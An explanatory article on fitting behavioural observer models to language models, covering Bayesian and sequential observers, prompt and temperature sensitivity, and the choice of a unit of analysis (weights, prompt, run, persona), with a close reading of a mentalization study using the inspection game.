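# Prompt sensitivity and the definition of the observer when behavioural models are fitted to language models

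## What does it mean to fit an observer model to a language model?

An observer model is an equation that predicts a person's answers from the stimuli they saw and a few parameters, which are numbers specific to that person. Such equations come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how judgements of length, duration or brightness depend on the physical quantities. Researchers now fit the same equations to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe or show the stimuli in a prompt, collect the answers, find the parameter values that best reproduce them, and interpret those values as signs of a strategy inside the system. The observer is whatever the researcher assumes produces the answers and has its own parameters, so in an experiment with people, each person is an observer.

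### Inferring a strategy from stimuli and answers

Psychophysicists cannot see the rule that turns a stimulus into an answer. When the observer picks one of several options, researchers usually assume that the observer has an internal, probabilistic rule and estimate it from many pairs of stimulus and response, as Bak and Pillow (2018) describe in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*. The same logic applies when the answer is a number. Glasauer and Shi (2022), in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, analysed an experiment in which 14 people watched a stimulus on a screen and then held down a key for as long as they thought it had lasted. Each person did this 400 times, with durations between 400 and 1,900 milliseconds. People in such experiments tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate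 long ones, a bias that psychologists call central tendency or regression to the mean. Researchers can estimate the strength of this bias for each person by fitting a model to that person's answers.

To fit a model, the researcher writes down an equation with unknown parameters, tries some values, computes how probable the person's actual answers would be under those values, and adjusts the values until that probability is as high as possible. To compare two equations, the researcher fits both and usually scores them with a measure such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each free parameter.

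A single answer gives almost no information about a parameter, so the researcher has to pool hundreds, and pooling makes sense only if the same rule produced them all. Suppose a person gives their expectations a weight of 0.1 in the first half of a session and 0.5 in the second. A fit to the whole session will return something near 0.3, which was not the person's weight at any point. It seems reasonable to assume that parameters stay constant, since the person, the instructions and the apparatus stay the same throughout, but researchers make this assumption mostly because they could not get an estimate without it.

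It can also be false. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) fitted a model with several hidden states to the choices of 37 mice, which turned a wheel to report which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. A three-state model predicted the choices better than a one-state model in all 37 mice. One example mouse was right on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% in an "engaged" state and on 60% and 58% in two states biased to the left and right. It changed state at least once in about 71% of its 90-trial sessions. In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025) later chose a four-state model for mice in a version of the task where the side more likely to show the pattern kept changing. Still, these states lasted for many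 trials at a stretch, and it was clear which mouse they belonged to.

### The linear and the static Bayesian observer

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) applied this approach to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-5 Mini. The language models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio between two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. Ma and colleagues fitted three main kinds of observer model to the answers.

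The simplest is the linear observer:

answer = slope × stimulus + intercept + noise

The noise is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width is another parameter. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 describe an observer that is right on average. A slope below 1 brings the answers closer together and, with a suitable intercept, produces central tendency, although the equation does not explain why this occurs.

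The static Bayesian observer does make one. It treats the stimulus as uncertain evidence and combines it with a prior, meaning an expectation about what stimuli are like that the observer holds before the current one appears. "Static" means that this expectation stays fixed over the trials. The answer is a weighted average:

answer = (1 − prior weight) × stimulus + prior weight × prior mean + noise

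The prior weight is the share of the estimate that comes from the prior expectation. It depends on two precisions, a precision being the inverse of a variance, so that a sharp measurement has a high precision and a blurry one a low precision:

prior weight = prior precision ÷ (prior precision + stimulus precision)

Suppose an observer expects markers around 0.5 on a line and sees one at 0.8, four-fifths of the way along. If the stimulus precision is 4 and the prior precision is 1, the prior weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 and the stimulus weight is 0.8. The average answer is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is a fifth of the way from the marker to the observer's expectation.

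The prior's weight depends only on the ratio of the precisions, so precisions of 400 for the measurement and 100 for the prior leave it unchanged. They are also more realistic on a line of length 1, since they correspond to standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* explains, for judgements of bodies, why an observer might rely on the prior, as in answering 0.74 when the evidence points to 0.8. Doing so biases individual answers towards the mean but makes them less scattered, and the second effect can outweigh the first. With these precisions, the expected squared error falls by a fifth, from 0.0025 to 0.002, provided that the stimuli follow the prior.

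### Why one good fit does not establish Bayesian inference

A linear observer with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1 gives an average answer of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74 for a stimulus of 0.8, 0.5 for a stimulus of 0.5, and 0.26 for a stimulus of 0.2. The static Bayesian observer above gives exactly the same answers, because its equation multiplies out to the same straight line. The slope is one minus the prior weight, and the intercept is the prior weight times the prior mean. Any linear fit with a slope between 0 and 1 therefore has an equivalent static Bayesian observer. If both have the same noise term, they will fit the data from that one condition equally well, however much data there is. AIC could then differ between them only if the researcher counts a different number of parameters for each.

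A Bayesian model can perfectly fit an observer that computes nothing like a posterior probability (the result of combining evidence with a prior), such as one that shrinks every number by a fixed proportion and adds a constant. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. They include a linear observer to capture non-probabilistic habits such as drifting towards an anchor, and they do not count a good fit in an unchanging condition as proof of Bayesian behaviour. BayesBench, the benchmark they built from these tasks, instead measures how the prior weight changes when the conditions change.

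That is a better test, but it depends more on the assumption that the parameters are stable. If the prior weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when an image is blurred, we can attribute the rise to the blur only by assuming that the weight would otherwise have stayed near 0.2.

If a language model reads the stimulus correctly every time, all the observer models make the same predictions. The slope is 1 and the prior weight is 0, so the answers show nothing about the language model's strategy. Ma and colleagues also point this out, and it is a practical problem with text stimuli, which a capable language model may read without error.

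### The sequential observer

The third observer lets its expectation move. Engineers know it as the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Before each trial the observer predicts that the next stimulus will resemble its last estimate, give or take some random drift. When the stimulus arrives, the observer moves from the prediction towards the stimulus by a fraction called the gain, and the result serves both as the answer (apart from noise) and as the starting point for the next prediction:

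new estimate = prediction + gain × (stimulus − prediction)

The gain corresponds to one minus the prior weight. It is high when the observer's prediction is more uncertain than the measurement. If the observer assumes little drift, its prediction becomes more certain over trials, so the gain falls and the prediction settles. If it assumes a lot of drift, the gain stays high and the prediction keeps following the latest stimulus.

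If this observer starts with a prediction of 0.5 and its gain is held at 0.8, its answer to a stimulus of 0.8 is 0.74, the same as for the other two observers. Its answer differs from theirs on the next trial because its prediction is now 0.74. The table gives the average answers to a second stimulus of 0.2.

| First stimulus | Second stimulus | Linear observer's second answer | Static Bayesian observer's second answer | Sequential observer's second answer |
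| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.308 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.212 |

The two sequential answers average 0.26. If a researcher shuffles the stimuli and plots only the mean answer to each, the sequential observer produces the same straight line as the others. The researcher can identify it only from the order of the trials.

Even among people doing the same task on the same equipment, the model that predicts answers best differs from person to person. Petzschner and Glasauer (2011), in *Iterative Bayesian Estimation as an Explanation for Range and Regression Effects*, had explained people's errors in reproducing distances and turns by an expectation that updates from trial to trial, whereas other researchers explained similar errors in timing by a fixed expectation. Glasauer and Shi found that both accounts reproduce central tendency equally well, so they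 measured how far each person's error depended on the previous stimulus. A static observer, whose expectation is fixed, predicts no dependence. The 14 people in the duration experiment showed some, though on average less than the simple sequential observer predicts. A combined observer model with one more parameter predicted held-out answers best for 8 of them, and the static observer was enough for the other 6.

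*Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference* (Thurley, 2016) describes an observer with two noisy accumulators, one that runs while the stimulus lasts and one that runs during the reproduction until it hits a threshold. The threshold blends the current measurement with the threshold from the previous trial. If both accumulators run at the same rate, the average answer is again a straight line in the stimulus. For example, a memory weight of 0.8 and stimuli that average 0.5 give a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1. Thurley offers this as a way a brain might carry out the error-reducing strategy that Bayesian equations describe, so the two accounts don't really conflict. But their parameters have different meanings, so the same behaviour could be reported as trust in a prior or as the persistence of a threshold.

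### Parameters for choices and for learning

Other studies borrow their equations from research on decisions, most often from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk. The version that researchers usually fit has three parameters.

- Risk preference sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. If the value of a sum grows only as its square root, a sure $50 beats a coin flip for $100.
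- Loss aversion is the factor by which losses outweigh gains. At a value of 2, and setting aside the curvature from the first parameter, losing $10 hurts as much as winning $20 pleases.
- Probability weighting bends the stated chances. An observer with strong weighting may treat a 1% chance as though it were about 5%, which makes lottery tickets and insurance look attractive.

Reinforcement learning models, which describe learning from reward, add a learning rate. After each outcome, the observer moves its expectation towards the reward it received by that fraction of the difference between the two. For example, if the expected reward is 0.5, the actual reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new expectation is 0.6. With a rate of 0 the observer never learns, and with a rate of 1 its expectation always equals the last reward. The update has the same form as the sequential observer's,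 with the learning rate in place of the gain.

### What a language model receives on each trial

A person in a timing experiment hears the instructions once and remembers them, along with the earlier trials, for the rest of the experiment. Calls to a language model through a programming interface are stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The prompt for each trial therefore has to contain the whole experiment up to that point.

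Ma and colleagues begin the input with a system prompt, a standing instruction that assigns the role and fixes the format of the answer. For one task it opens with "You are a line-length ratio estimator" and instructs the language model to return the number without any reasoning. (GPT-5 Mini does not allow its reasoning to be switched off, so they set it to the lowest level.) The earlier trials follow, each with its stimulus and the language model's answer, and then the new stimulus as text, image or both. The researcher decides how many earlier trials to include. One condition limited the history to 3 trials and another to 20.

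A person's prior, the expectation that pulls answers towards the middle, is held in memory, but a language model's has to come from training or from the text of the current call. The researcher writes the system prompt and stores the history, and could shorten that history, reorder it or fill it with answers that the language model never gave. A sequential observer may fit the answers very well, but the "previous estimate" in its equation is then text that the researcher stores and the language model processes again on each call.

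The researcher also sets the sampling temperature. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At 1 they stay the same, below 1 likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Ma and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.7 throughout.

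Temperature can change the fitted prior weight as well as the noise, even when the language model, prompt and stimulus stay the same. Suppose that, for the marker at 0.8, a language model gives the answer "0.7" a probability of 80% and "0.9" a probability of 20%, treating each number as a single token for simplicity. At temperature 1 the average answer is 0.74, and with a prior mean of 0.5 the fitted prior weight is 0.2. At temperature 0.7 the probability of "0.7" rises to about 88%, the average falls to about 0.724 and the prior weight rises to about 0.25. At temperature 0 every answer is 0.7 and the prior weight is a third. The size of this effect in real experiments depends on how lopsided the probabilities are, but in principle a fitted prior weight describes a language model at a particular temperature.

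### Who is the subject?

Researchers who fit observer models to people usually want to describe individuals. Wiecki (2018), in *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry*, argues for replacing symptom-based diagnoses with fitted parameters that objectively describe how a particular patient's mind works. This approach depends on the patients already being distinct, which they are in the clinic. Similarly, Glasauer and Shi had 14 sets of parameters to estimate in the duration experiment because 14 people took part.

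A researcher could collect the same 5,600 answers from a single language model in an afternoon, but would then have to decide how to divide them into subjects. The answers might come from 14 runs of 400 trials, where each run is one pass through the experiment with its own replayed history, or from 5,600 separate calls with no history. They might also come from one prompt or from 14 differently worded ones. A hierarchical fit estimates parameters for each subject together with the spread of the group, so every answer needs a subject label. With people, the label records who gave the answer, but with a language model the experimenter has to invent it. The software will return a group mean and a spread whatever labels the experimenter chooses.

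## What could count as one observer in a language model?

Suppose a researcher asks one language model to estimate the positions of markers on a line. Her prompt tells the model to adopt one of two personas, a land surveyor or a hurried shopper, and she words the question in three ways. For each combination of persona and wording, she completes ten runs of 100 trials and fits the static Bayesian observer to each run. The table gives invented values for the average prior weight in each combination.

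| Persona | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyor | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shopper | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The ten runs behind each average differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researcher has 60 runs in all and could describe them as coming from 1, 2, 3, 6 or 60 observers.

Philosophers who ask what an AI system's "self" might be face the same choice. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around an instance, a model or a persona. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six options from recent work: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system together with its surroundings. For someone fitting observer models, five candidates are worth taking seriously: the trained weights, the weights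 with a fixed prompt, a single run, a persona, and a population of people from which each answer is a draw.

### The trained weights

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same across calls, whatever the prompt, so they are the obvious counterpart of a person's brain. A psychologist who rewords a question and gets a different answer still assumes she is testing the same person.

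Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, rely on something like this view when they praise language models as experimental subjects. They point out that researchers can run many experiments on the same subject in parallel. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on that subject with one detail changed to see whether it mattered, which is hard to do with people because they remember the first version. Both advantages assume that the subject stays the same when the prompt changes, as the weights do.

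On this reading our researcher has one observer with a prior weight of 0.30, a figure that matches only one of her six combinations. Individual differences would have to be differences between language models, so she would need to test many models, and these are not an ideal sample. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models are not independent of one another, partly because developers derive newer models from older ones and partly because text generated by older models ends up in the training data. There are also few language models to test. According to *GYROval* (2026), significance tests on panels of 11 to 20 language models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%.

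### The weights with a fixed prompt

The problem with treating the weights as the observer is that they can't produce answers on their own. Elsewhere in the same paper, Holtzman and Tan say that a language model becomes a complete system that researchers can evaluate only when combined with a prompt and a decoding method (the rule for picking tokens, which includes the temperature). They compare this to measuring a computer program's efficiency, which makes sense only on particular hardware.

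This candidate comes closest to guaranteeing the stable parameters that a fit needs. If the model's weights, the whole input and the temperature are the same, the probabilities of the answers are the same, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Our researcher would have six observers, with prior weights from 0.10 to 0.55. She could instead treat the persona as a condition for every observer, as a psychologist might test each person both rested and tired. She would then have three observers, one for each wording, and each would have a prior weight 0.20 higher as a shopper than as a surveyor.

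Her conclusions then cover only the prompts she used. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a study of GPT-4, applies to language models a warning that Herbert Clark gave language researchers in 1973. An experimenter who thinks people do some task better with nouns than with verbs might draw up a list of each, test many people and find a significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter, using different lists, might find a significant advantage for verbs. Both would have treated their words as the only ones of interest, when they were a sample from a much larger set. Testing more people doesn't help, because everyone sees the same words. Similarly, our researcher could run the surveyor prompt a thousand times in wording A and get a very precise 0.10, although wording C would have given her 0.35.

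This would be less of a problem if researchers could tell in advance which wordings are equivalent. *Can We Count on LLMs?* reports that intuitions about this can be badly wrong, and that a change that makes no difference to people may still affect a language model. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites an experiment in which GPT models reversed many of their moral preferences when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

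### A single run

Two runs can diverge even under the same prompt. Sampling might produce 0.7 as the first answer in one run and 0.9 in another. If each call includes the earlier trials, later answers may stay consistent with the first. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues more generally that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware running it.

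The idea suits the sequential observer especially well, because two runs with different histories should have different expectations, just as two people would. Counted this way, our researcher has 60 observers. *This Is So Claude!* describes a version of the view in which a change of language model ends the observer, even if the user sees one continuous conversation. On that version, a provider that swapped the language model halfway through a long experiment would also replace the observer.

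A run is an observer only if something connects its trials. If every trial is a separate call with no history, the researcher could shuffle the answers among the ten runs of a prompt without losing any information. The fitted prior weights would still differ slightly between runs, but only because noisy data produce estimation error.

### One individual or a whole population?

Economists who use language models as stand-ins for people have to decide what the models' answers represent. Liang (2025) sets out three possibilities in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. A language model might be one representative agent that gives the most common human answer. It might be the whole human population, with each answer a random draw from the range of human behaviour. Or it might be a collection of identities that suitable prompts can bring out. Liang doesn't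 choose between them, and thinks researchers need a clearer account before they use language models as subjects on a larger scale.

On the population reading, if a model gives an answer a probability of 80%, then 80% of people would give that answer. This reading is attractive because language models learn from text by many people and compute probabilities for a range of answers. If it were right, variation that counts as noise on the other readings would be disagreement between people, and the results would apply to people.

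Liang reports evidence against this from Mei and colleagues' 2024 comparison of language models and people in economic games. The models' answers varied far less than people's. People's answers also formed several peaks, which suggests distinct groups, whereas the models' answers usually formed one. Mei and colleagues describe the models' variation as occurring within one subject.

They did find that a language model's answer was, on average, more probable under the human distribution than a randomly chosen person's answer. But Liang points out that a system with no variation can get the best score on this measure. If 60% of people split a sum equally and 40% keep everything, a random person's answer has an expected probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while the answer of a system that always splits equally has a probability of 0.6.

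Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) make a more basic objection in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*. A language model assigns probabilities to the continuations of a particular text, so its predictions vary between items (concrete versions of a task) but not between people. To test whether even the variation between items is realistic, they used a game about three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. In one half of the game, a speaker says "blue" and the listener has to guess which object the speaker means. Taken literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. A listener who thinks about the speaker will favour the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

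They gave 302 people four items each, from a set of 100 that differed in details such as the colours and the order of the objects. The probabilities from a version of GPT-3.5 queried in August 2023 varied widely between items, while people's choices did not. None of six versions of LLaMA 2 captured the human variation between items either. Newer systems might do better on this test, but the point about people doesn't depend on how capable the language model is.

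Some people consistently take words literally, and others consistently reason about the speaker. Franke and colleagues doubt that temperature can stand in for such differences. If half of all listeners chose between the two blue objects at random and the other half always chose the square, 75% of choices overall would go to the square, and a language model could match that figure exactly. Over ten trials, however, half of the people would choose the square about five times and the other half would choose it ten times, while ten separate calls to the model would typically produce it seven or eight times.

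The same thing can happen with the prior weight. If half of the people have a prior weight of 0 and the other half have one of 0.4, and all of them expect markers around 0.5, a fit to their pooled answers will return 0.2, a weight that none of them has. Their disagreement leaves a clue, because it adds scatter to the answers for markers far from 0.5 but not for a marker at 0.5. However, a single observer whose prior weight switched at random between 0 and 0.4 would produce the same pattern, so a researcher with only one answer per draw can't tell the two cases apart.

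The population reading therefore requires several answers from each simulated person. If each of the 6,000 answers in our data set comes from a different person, the researcher can't estimate a prior weight for any one person. If each run is a person, she again has 60 observers, and she has to show that, under the same prompt, answers within a run are more alike than answers from different runs.

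### The case for personas

One way to hold a simulated person fixed is to describe them in the prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) simulates different subjects by changing names in the prompt, and suggests that researchers could also vary details such as age or occupation. The role assigned in the prompt can change the answers a lot. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Liang reports that language models in Mei and colleagues' study accepted offers as low as $1 when told to act as a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 out of $100 when told to act as a legislator.

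*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to treat the character as the observer. A language model continues text. If the text opens with a description of a helpful expert, the most plausible continuation is what such a person would say, so the system in effect plays the part. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the language model plus the software that samples from it, from the characters it produces. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or preferences of its own, although a character can appear to have them. If that is right, a parameter such as loss aversion describes a character rather than the model's weights.

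In their account, characters are also less definite than people. In 20 questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot generally doesn't, unless it writes the object down. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think roles work the same way. The prompt allows a range of characters, and the conversation narrows it. "A land surveyor" could be cautious or slapdash, and each run may end up with a different surveyor.

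*This Is So Claude!* describes two ways of counting observers. On the model-persona view, runs of one language model that share a persona count as one observer, so our researcher has two observers, with prior weights of 0.20 and 0.40. On the instance-persona view, the surveyor in one run is a separate observer from the surveyor in another, so the researcher again has 60 observers.

If she settles on two, the differences between wordings count as noise. In this data set they have a larger effect than the personas do, since the prior weight rises by 0.25 from wording A to wording C but by only 0.20 from surveyor to shopper. A conclusion about the surveyor would apply to other prompts that bring out the same character in this language model, but not to real surveyors.

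Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to the assistants that companies release. They argue that later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. If they are right, a prompt without a persona measures the Assistant and is not a neutral measurement of the language model.

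As part of their evidence, they cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found a direction in language models' internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles the Assistant. The same direction exists before the later training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Emotional conversations can move the model away from the Assistant end of this direction, so the observer might change during a run even if the instructions stay the same.

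However, Marks and colleagues attribute some errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the limits of the underlying language model rather than to the character, much as a novelist's ignorance can end up in a character's dialogue. Similarly, some fitted parameters could reflect the language model and others the persona. The noise might depend on how well the language model reads a blurred image, whichever persona it adopts, while the risk preference might depend on the persona. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. Anthropic adds in its summary of the *persona selection model* that the account may fit less well as the later training becomes longer and more intensive.

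### What the choice does to the result

The next table applies all five candidates to the 60 runs. The weights with a fixed prompt appear twice, because the researcher can treat the persona either as part of the prompt or as a condition.

| One observer is | Number of observers | Noise | Individual differences | The conclusion covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | 1 | Personas, wordings, runs and trials | None, with one language model | This language model under similar prompts |
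| A persona | 2 | Wordings, runs and trials | Between personas | The same characters in this language model |
| The weights with one wording (persona as a condition) | 3 | Runs and trials | Between wordings | These three wordings with these two personas |
| The weights with one full prompt | 6 | Runs and trials | Between prompts | These six prompts |
| A run | 60 | Trials | Between runs | Further runs under the same prompts |
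| A member of a population, simulated for one run | 60 | Trials | Between simulated people | People, if the simulated ones resemble them |

The choice also affects how precise the result looks. If the researcher treats all 60 runs as independent, her average prior weight of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.02. If she first averages the runs under each prompt and uses the six averages as her data, the standard error is 0.066, more than three times as large. *GYROval* gives a formula from survey sampling, the design effect, that explains the gap:

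design effect = 1 + correlation × (runs per prompt − 1)

The correlation is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. Here it is about 0.91, so the design effect is about 9.2. The 60 runs therefore provide as much evidence about prompts in general as about 6.5 independent runs (60 ÷ 9.2). Even this is an overestimate, because the six prompts use only three wordings. If she wants the average for just these six prompts, only the variation between runs of the same prompt matters, and the standard error falls below 0.01.

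So the same average can have a standard error of 0.066, 0.02 or less than 0.01. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) advises researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance. Otherwise, they could pick whichever unit makes the result look best.

### What a full specification must state

Other researchers also need enough detail to set up the same observer again. Lin asks for the version, the query date, the sampling settings and the exact prompts, along with the raw outputs and the code. For a fitted observer model, a full specification has eight parts:

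- **Model version:** the exact identifier, since one product name can cover several versions.
- **System prompt:** the full text, including any persona, or a statement that there was none.
- **Wording:** every version of the question, and how the stimulus appears in it.
- **Answer format:** for example, a number with two decimals or a choice between labelled options, with the labels and their order.
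- **History length:** how many earlier trials each call contains, and whether the answers in them are the language model's own.
- **Temperature:** the value, together with any other setting that affects how the software draws tokens.
- **Reasoning setting:** whether the language model could reason before answering, and at what level.
- **Date of access:** the day or days of the experiment, because providers sometimes update a language model without announcing it.

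In our example, the system prompt and the wording vary, and the other six should stay the same. The researcher has to say whether each change of persona or wording creates a new observer or puts the same observer in a new condition.

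## Can repeated runs of one language model serve as participants?

The easiest way to get many subjects from one language model is to repeat the experiment and count each run as a participant. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Between August and October 2025, they collected 2,099 runs from four language models and compared them with 251 people to find out whether the models mentalize. Mentalizing means working out what someone else believes or intends and using that to decide what to do.

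### The inspection game

In this game the participant plays an employee who chooses on each trial whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect, and by working if the employer does. A computer program played the employer for 150 trials. It tracked the employee's choices, allowed for how the employee might react to the program's choices, and added some randomness.

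Sohail and colleagues fitted four observer models:

- Reinforcement learning learns only from the employee's own payoffs and ignores what the employer does.
- Fictitious play tracks how often the employer inspects and picks the best reply.
- Influence play does the same, but also allows for the employer's reaction to the employee's past choices. A parameter called the second-order weight sets the size of this adjustment. At 0, influence play turns into fictitious play.
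- Mixed equilibrium involves no learning. The employee works with the same probability on every trial.

Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 49 runs with a standard prompt, and DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 completed 50 each. Each of these three models then completed another 50 runs with a prompt that asked it to predict the employer's choice on every trial. GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers, completed 100 runs with the standard prompt only. The temperature was 0 for every language model except GPT-5, which OpenAI restricted to a temperature of 1. The human group had 67 people.

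At temperature 0 there is no random sampling, so the 50 runs probably differed because the employer's choices were partly random. Those choices went into the next prompt as part of the history, so each run soon had a different input. Each prompt also contained only the last ten trials. By trial 100, nothing from the first 89 trials was left in the text, and a peculiarity of one run could last only if each stretch of ten trials reproduced it in the next. A person who starts the game suspicious of the employer can stay suspicious for all 150 trials even if recent trials don't renew the suspicion.

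### Why near-identical runs upset a hierarchical fit

Sohail and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to each group, treating every person or run as a subject. They therefore needed a prior for the group mean, which describes how plausible the analyst considers each value before seeing the data. This prior is separate from the observer's expectations. For people, they used a diffuse prior that treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. When they first tried the same priors on the language models, the group estimates were unstable, which they consider consistent with the runs being nearly identical.

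A possible explanation is that DeepSeek rarely changed its choice. With the standard prompt, it did so on 0.4% of trials, or about 0.6 times in a run of 150, so many runs can't have contained even one change. An employee who always shirks might have a low learning rate, or might have a high one and never meet a reason to change. In a group of people, the participants who do change their choices make the group mean easier to estimate. Fifty near-copies of one run all leave the learning rate uncertain in the same way, and if the prior doesn't favour any value either, the estimate can end up almost anywhere.

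The fitting may also have run into a computational problem. Fitting software explores possible parameter values in small steps. If the runs are almost identical, their parameters have to stay close to the group mean, so the software can barely change the mean without changing the parameters of all 50 runs at once.

Sohail and colleagues kept the hierarchical structure but changed the prior for the language models' group means to one that favours middling values, with a median of 0.5. They used the same prior for the spread as for people. The estimated spread between runs was near zero for every language model, including GPT-5 at a temperature of 1. Random sampling of tokens therefore seems to have added noise to the choices without giving the runs lasting differences.

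The new prior stabilised the estimates, but it can't add information that isn't in the answers. Where the answers hardly constrain a parameter, its group mean will partly reflect the prior the analyst chose.

### Links between parameters and behaviour

If the parameters of influence play measure what they are supposed to, they should predict simple features of behaviour. Sohail and colleagues expected participants with a higher second-order weight to switch between working and shirking more often and to earn more, and those with a higher learning rate to follow the employer's last move more closely. All three predictions held among people.

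The links were weaker among the language models and only some held, although the links with switching and with the employer's last move were often statistically significant. Sohail and colleagues attribute this significance to the lack of variation in the estimates and conclude that the results can be interpreted only for people.

A significant correlation between the estimated second-order weight and switching can mean little. Suppose that 50 runs all have exactly the same true weight. By chance, some contain a few more switches than others, and because the software estimates the weight from those same switches, it gives these runs a slightly higher value. The estimated weight then correlates with switching even though the true weight never varied. The same thing happens with people, but their real differences are large enough to give the correlation some meaning.

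### What changed when the prompt asked for a prediction

Asking for a prediction changed which behavioural model fit best for all three language models that were asked. The best fit changed from reinforcement learning to fictitious play for DeepSeek, and from reinforcement learning to influence play for GPT-4.1. For Gemini, no learning model beat the mixed equilibrium under the standard prompt, but influence play was clearly the best fit under the prediction prompt. All three also earned more when asked for a prediction.

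A winning model is only the best of the candidates, so Sohail and colleagues added a generative check. They used each group's winning model to simulate 2,000 complete data sets, in which every simulated participant built up its own history. They counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages fell within 5 percentage points of the real group average.

| Group | Winning model | Chose "work", real | Chose "work", simulated | Switched, real | Switched, simulated |
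| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek, with prediction | Fictitious play | 40% | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, with prediction | Influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini, with prediction | Influence play | 23% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
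| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

DeepSeek chose to work on 1.4% of trials, but the learning model fitted to it did so on 66%. An observer model can rank first in the model comparison and still be this far off because the comparison scores its prediction for each trial given the real history up to that point. After a long run of shirking, more shirking is easy to predict. In the generative check, the observer model is instead run on a history it generates itself.

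The direction of the error is also hard to reconcile with any learning from reward. An employer who tracks an employee that nearly always shirks will tend to inspect, so a participant who learned from payoffs should shift towards working. The simulated participants did, and they earned about 50% more than the real DeepSeek runs, which kept shirking.

The fits were much better, though not perfect, with the request for a prediction. The winning model for GPT-4.1 reproduced the share of work, the switching and the payoff. The winning model for DeepSeek did not reproduce the share of work, and those for Gemini and GPT-5 did not reproduce the switching. I trust the human fit and the fit to GPT-4.1 with prediction more than the rest.

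GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Yet influence play, the most sophisticated of the four strategies, best described Gemini, whose stated predictions were wrong more often than right.

### How 566 runs became 188 participants

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. Each of the 184 people included in the fits played 40 trials against each of the three programs, 120 in all. Each language model run had 40 trials against only one program. Sohail and colleagues collected 566 runs each from DeepSeek and GPT-5 with the standard prompt, and 568 more from DeepSeek with the request for a prediction.

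To match the human data, they joined three runs, one per opponent, into a single "participant" and fitted one set of parameters to all 120 trials. This turned 566 runs into 188 participants, with two runs left over. They gave two reasons for thinking this harmless. First, the observer models carry no memory from one opponent to the next, so they already treat the blocks as separate. Second, permuting the individual runs produced no significant differences in the parameter estimates.

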